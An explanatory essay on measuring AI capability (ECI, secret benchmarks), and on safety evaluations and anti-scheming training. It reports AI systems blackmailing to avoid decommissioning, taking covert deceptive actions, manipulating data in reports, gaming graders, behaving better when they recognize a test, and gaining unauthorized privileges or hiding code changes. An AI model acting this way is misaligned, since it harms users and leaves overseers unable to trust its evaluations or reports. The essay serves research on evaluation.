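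Gregory Lewis writes in the forum post *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that people's scores fall roughly along one line and models' scores along another, and that the two lines match poorly. He thinks this mismatch is the jagged frontier, and that human ability is only our default point of view. He suggests that a bat would find people's abilities jagged too, because their vision is extraordinary and their sonar is terrible.

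A single number works poorly once people are added to the data. Most people do very well on ARC-style puzzles and little better than chance on GPQA, while many models do the reverse, and no single ranking of difficulty can produce both results. One extension of ECI therefore uses four axes: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and older question-answering tests. In this version, the leading models score above every group of people in science but below human experts in fluid intelligence. The data cover only about 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark, and the axes became stable only after the builders added assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as average people at everything.

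The ADeLe Team choose the abilities in advance. They rate each test question on 18 scales, such as how much attention, reasoning or knowledge of a given science it demands, and estimate how high a demand each model can handle on each scale. They then use this profile to predict whether the model will answer a new question correctly. For 15 models, none newer than early 2025, the predictions were nearly as good on kinds of task that the method hadn't seen as on familiar ones. Given one question that a model got right and one it got wrong, the method rated the first as more likely to be answered correctly 73 to 85% of the time on unseen kinds of task, depending on the model, and 78 to 88% of the time on familiar ones. Such a profile can reveal a weakness that all models share, but only if one of the scales measures it.

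### Lewis's objection to the scale

Lewis also objects to treating ECI as a scale with equal units. Epoch AI says the units are arbitrary but that changes in slope indicate faster or slower progress. That holds only if a point represents the same amount of improvement everywhere on the scale.

Lewis replies that what counts as an equal step depends on the curve σ. Going from 27% to 50% on a benchmark counts as one unit, and going from 50% to 88% counts as two, because Epoch picked a standard curve and assumed that it has the same basic shape for every benchmark. He considers the choice of curve a fairly minor problem in practice. The broad picture barely changes if we replace each model's ECI with its rank.

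Lewis worries more that benchmarks and models develop together. Benchmark builders want tests that separate current models, so the index, ECI, measures whatever the latest tests measure. ECI began to rise faster around the middle of 2024, when labs were moving to reasoning models. Many new benchmarks from around then tested mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which the new models were good at. By Lewis's calculation, benchmarks from 2024 onwards separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as earlier ones, which is what he would expect if the tests had moved toward the models' strengths. He calls the evidence far from conclusive.

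Critics say that labs make their training more like the benchmarks. Lewis describes the reverse, in which benchmark builders make their tests more like the labs' training, perhaps without anyone at a lab copying a test. In both cases, scores rise faster than ability at the work people want done. An outsider who sees only that training and tests have become more alike can't tell which group made the change.

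### A test that nobody prepared for

Burnham proposed distinguishing the deep world from the contingent one by finding an uncontaminated benchmark that measures something unusual and checking whether scores on it correlate with the general component. They should correlate in the deep world, even though no lab has worked on the task, whereas in the contingent world a high general score would be little help in predicting them.

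He saw two difficulties. Outsiders don't know what labs have trained on, so they can't be sure that a task is unusual for a model. Benchmarks on which top models do badly also attract more attention, so the unusual tests people hear about may not be a fair sample. For example, ARC-AGI-3 began as an unusual test, but its designers had looked for games that models would do badly on.

Epoch AI has since built something close to what Burnham had in mind. In *Mystery Game Puzzles* (2026), a model must find the single best move in each of 100 positions from a variant of a well-known game. Epoch won't name the game, and it publishes no prompts, positions or transcripts. Labs that knew the game could use a program to generate unlimited practice positions, just as Epoch used one to make the test.

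Epoch AI reported in August 2026 that AI systems have improved at these puzzles, and it thinks labs are unlikely to have trained them on the game. It thinks this rules out the strongest claim, that models are bad at anything far from their training. It considers the question much less settled for tasks that are further from training or harder to check. The game is also well known, so the pre-training data presumably included text about it, even if the models were never trained to play it.

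Burnham's test has two parts, an improvement and a correlation, and Epoch reports only the improvement. As the example of skills A and B showed, any two scores that rise from one release to the next will correlate. A more convincing test would compare models released within a few months of each other and check whether those with a higher ECI also do better at the secret game.

A board game provides similar evidence. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) tested models on one part of Earthborne Rangers, a complicated game. That part takes an experienced person two to four hours to play. Repeated play made little difference to the models' scores, which stayed well below an expert's. GPT-6 Astra came out two months later, and Epoch AI now finds that frontier models do better on average than the median human player. A lab is unlikely to build training tasks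 around this game, so the gain probably came from skills models had learned elsewhere. However, planning over many turns is useful in many other environments, including ones that labs do pay for.

Epoch's public *Chess Puzzles* (2025) would make a good comparison for the secret game. The format is almost identical, and a chess engine can produce as many practice positions as a lab wants. When it came out in December 2025, the best model solved less than 40% of the puzzles, while the two best of five human players solved 75% of their samples. If labs have been training their models on chess, those models should beat the scores ECI predicts by more on the chess puzzles than on the secret game. If the gains come from a general ability, scores on the two tests should rise about equally.

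## Safety behavior: training on scenarios built like safety tests

Epoch AI can keep its game secret from the labs, but a lab's own safety tests lack this protection because the same company trains the model and writes the tests.

Many of these tests are honeypots, invented situations in which misbehaving would help the model reach its goal. In a well-known one from Anthropic, a model that handles a company's email learns that a man called Kyle is about to decommission it, and that he is having an affair. The score is the share of runs in which the model blackmails him. To lower that score, a lab can write thousands of similar scenarios and train the model to behave well in them. The model may then behave well in general, or only in scenarios like these.

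The difference matters more for safety behavior than for a coding score. If a model passes SWE-bench but writes bad code, its users soon notice. Hardly anyone will ever see what a model does when it faces shutdown and could prevent it, so the test may be the only evidence of how it would behave. Training on near-copies of the test can make that evidence unreliable and leave the lab with no other way to find the problem.

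### OpenAI and Apollo's anti-scheming training

OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, tried to train models to stop scheming, meaning pursuing a hidden agenda while appearing to cooperate. They measured a simpler behavior, covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task (OpenAI, *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models*, 2025).

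Versions of two OpenAI reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, were trained to read a short set of principles and reason about them before acting. The first principle forbids covert actions and strategic deception. Others require the model to report violations and to refuse openly if it can't comply. The training scenarios covered a narrow range, all about resisting incentives to break rules in secret.

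The tests were much broader. They comprised 26 evaluations, built independently by different researchers, with more than 180 environments. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) lists sabotage, reward hacking and deliberate underperformance among the behaviors tested, in settings from software engineering to corporate offices.

| | o3 before | o3 after | o4-mini before | o4-mini after |
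|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert actions | 13% | 0.4% | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Reasoning that mentions being tested | 2.3% | 4.5% | 0.9% | 5.5% |

A thirtyfold drop on tests unlike the training is strong evidence of transfer. Training on narrow scenarios improved behavior fairly broadly, perhaps because the models learned principles along with the examples.

The improvement was smaller on conversations closer to ordinary use. On OpenAI's internal test based on realistic ChatGPT requests, the deception rate fell from 31.4% to 14.2%. A typical deception in this test is claiming to have improved a user's code without having done so. OpenAI cautions that it measured this rate differently, so the two results aren't directly comparable, and it doesn't fully understand why the rate didn't fall further. But a smaller improvement is roughly what we would see if some of the training's effect were limited to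 situations that look like safety tests.

A few serious failures also remained. In very rare cases, a model invented new principles or badly misrepresented the real ones. Further training on skills such as coding raised o4-mini's covert action rate from 0.3% to 0.8%, and the model began to treat the principles a little more like suggestions.

### When the model recognizes the test

The second row of the table shows evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. To find out whether this affects behavior, the researchers edited o3's written reasoning. Removing thoughts about being tested made covert actions more common, and adding such thoughts made them rarer. Part of the drop from 13% to 0.4% may therefore come from the model recognizing tests more often.

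However, o3's stated recognition that it was being tested can't explain most of the drop. After training, it mentioned being tested in 4.5% of samples. Even if it would otherwise have acted covertly in all of those, its rate would have been about 5%, still well below 13%. This assumes that the two percentages cover roughly the same tests. Unstated recognition is harder to rule out because it can't be counted this way.

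Evaluation awareness can also grow without any safety training. Apollo Research compared an early and a late version of a model from a separate OpenAI reinforcement learning run, which trained only for capabilities. The share of samples in which the model mentioned being tested rose from 2.0% to 20.6%.

One possible reason is that a model rewarded by graders learns to think about what graders want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested this with versions of o3 from a capabilities run. They fine-tuned two copies of each version on invented documents. The documents for one copy implied that the grader rewards honesty while OpenAI's leadership wants the task finished at any cost. The documents for the other copy implied the reverse. Each copy then faced a task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.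 The measure was:

Grader gap = (honesty rate when the grader rewards honesty) − (honesty rate when the grader rewards finishing)

A model that is equally honest whatever the grader rewards has a gap of zero. One that is honest 80% of the time when the grader rewards honesty and 30% when it doesn't has a gap of 50 points. The gap grew from small to large over the run, both in this test and in a second one about falsifying regulatory reports. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to an open model that other researchers had trained to reward hack. On a question of coding style, that model's gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

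The versions of o3 had no safety training, so a released model might be less sensitive to graders. But the result shows a limit of held-out tests. In the earlier cases of look-alike practice, a new type of test could separate a narrow skill from a broad one, because a model can't fix an unfamiliar program just by noticing that it is being graded. Noticing can be enough to make it behave honestly, though, so a model that recognizes tests in general could pass 26 new evaluations, or many more, and still behave differently when it thinks no one is checking.

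### Near-copies of the test compared with ethical advice

In *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic compared training on near-copies of its own tests with training on quite different material. The starting model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in an average of 22% of runs on three honeypots: the blackmail test, one about sabotaging research and one about framing someone for crimes.

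First they had Claude generate tens of thousands of similar scenarios, in which an assistant with a strong goal sees an unethical way to achieve it. They kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant behaved well and trained the model to imitate them. They then repeated this with better answers, which they got by instructing Claude to think carefully about ethics and transparency. They removed that instruction before training. The assistant did the right thing in both sets of transcripts, but in the second it more often explained why.

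In another dataset, the user faces the dilemma instead of the AI. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight, and asks the assistant for advice. The assistant gives a thoughtful answer in line with Claude's constitution, the document describing how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. These conversations involve no tools and no threat to the AI.

| Training data | Amount (tokens) | Misbehavior on the three tests |
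|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, good conduct | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, conduct with reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, more of it | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the advice data matched the best result from the near-copies with about a twenty-eighth of the text. The models differed more on an automated audit that covers a wider range of misbehavior. The model trained on advice had the best overall score, while training on the near-copies didn't reduce misbehavior on the audit, even though it had cut misbehavior on the test from 22% to 1%. Critics of benchmark-shaped training would predict this outcome.

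The released models fit this account. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. In situations very different from those scenarios, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the 4.6 models, which had no such training. But the other models are newer and differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment.

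Even the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of resemblance to the test, because Claude also revised the advice answers, rereading each finished conversation beside the relevant part of the constitution and rewriting the answer to fit it better. When Kutasov and colleagues left out this step, the misbehavior rate on the honeypots was 19%, barely lower than with no added training. Data unlike the test therefore helped little on its own, and most of the benefit came from the quality of the answers. Nobody has reported results from training on near-copies of the test with answers rewritten in the same way.

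### Reasons, stories and a safety curriculum made of chat

Kutasov and colleagues think the original misbehavior came mostly from a gap in training. Nearly all of Anthropic's safety data for Claude 4 was chat without tools, so the model learned to behave well in chat but had little safety training for work as an agent that reads email and runs commands. In one of the tests, it also misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, so some of its good behavior may have been tied to the Claude character.

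A small change to the format made scores on the honeypots improve slightly faster during training. The change added longer and more varied instructions, along with descriptions of tools that the model never needed, to existing chat scenarios, but kept the users' requests the same. More varied constraints similarly helped with instruction following.

They also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. In one experiment, a large set of this material cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning on harmlessness, during which the model's behavior improved further.

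The main reply to the charge, as it applies to safety, is that training that explains values has carried over to the test and to a broader audit, even though the training looked nothing like the test. OpenAI and Apollo's results support this, since their models also learned to reason from written principles.

The reply has limits, which Kutasov and colleagues mostly acknowledge. The evidence comes from Anthropic, which sells the model. The audit covers a finite list of failures, and the experiments mainly used the company's small and medium-sized models. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that these methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack in environments that encourage it. In later work, Anthropic found agents in other simulated deployments altering records, hiding a code change and mislabeling a transcript.

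### Good behavior that depends on the prompt

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can pass a standard test and still behave badly elsewhere. Earlier research had found that a model trained to write insecure code without warning the user may start giving malicious answers on unrelated subjects. Mixing harmless data into the training seems to fix this.

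Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful chat. The resulting models gave malicious answers to the standard test questions less than 0.4% of the time, even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture. But when the same questions came with an instruction to format the answer as Python code, a model trained on only 20% insecure code gave malicious answers 22.3% of the time.

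Another of their mixtures consisted of recipes. The fish recipes, 20% of the total, contained poison, and the rest were harmless. The trained model gave no malicious answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were malicious.

The harmless chat resembled the standard questions, so the model had learned to behave well on prompts of that kind. Training on 10,000 chat examples after the insecure code, instead of mixing the two, didn't fully fix the problem either. These experiments were small and artificial, and no lab would include poisoned recipes on purpose. But training environments with faulty graders can accidentally reward cheating, and labs dilute whatever a model learns from them with a lot of good data.

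Models can also behave differently across settings without being trained to. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) describes two nearly identical tasks in which an agent analyzes experimental data, checks whether the results meet statistical thresholds and writes a report. The agents misbehaved in 66.7% of runs when the report was for a journal submission, often by manipulating the data, but in only 4.5% when it was for renewing a research grant. A lab that tested only the grant version would have thought its models were honest.

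### Keeping the tests out of training

Some of this has changed what Anthropic trains on. The company had found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognized its safety tests, and that suppressing the model's internal signs of recognition made it misbehave moderately more. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, the company therefore removed the kinds of training data it suspected of increasing this recognition. It trained Opus 4.5 on nothing resembling a honeypot, and used data like the ethical advice instead.

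The change worked only in part. An early version of Opus 4.5 mentioned less often than Sonnet 4.5 that it was being tested, but the rate rose to about the same level during training. Anthropic suspects that training the model to think about why users ask for things also taught it to consider testing as a motive. Suppressing the signs that the model recognized a test now increased misbehavior only slightly, and suppressing random features sometimes had a similar effect. So Opus 4.5 still noticed the tests, but its good behavior seemed to depend less on noticing them.

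Anthropic withheld the full results of its honeypot tests for Claude Haiku 4.5, which had trained on near-copies of those tests. According to the system card passage that Willison quotes, the model clearly recognized all three scenarios, so Anthropic didn't trust the scores to represent the model's behavior in real situations.

By April 2026, Anthropic had a more formal procedure, described in its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview. The company wrote that it had not built near-copies of its safety evaluations to train on. When staff find a problem, they write a simple test that reproduces it and use that test to compare possible fixes. The training data for the fix must come from a different kind of scenario than the test, and staff keep the broader audits and monitoring out of the process as a final check. The separation isn't perfect, because audit findings still influence what staff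 decide to fix. Anthropic also acknowledges that repeatedly adjusting a model against a test can overfit the model to that test, even if no test data is used in training.

Anthropic saw the most worrying behavior in early versions of Mythos Preview when its staff used the model for complex work, not in its evaluations. In response, it added training environments that penalize actions such as gaining unauthorized privileges or destroying things to get around an obstacle. It deliberately made these environments unlike its evaluations and didn't try to recreate the settings where the problems had appeared, so any improvement there would have to come from transfer. Internal use can reveal misbehavior common enough for staff to encounter, but the company still has to rely on its tests for rarer situations.
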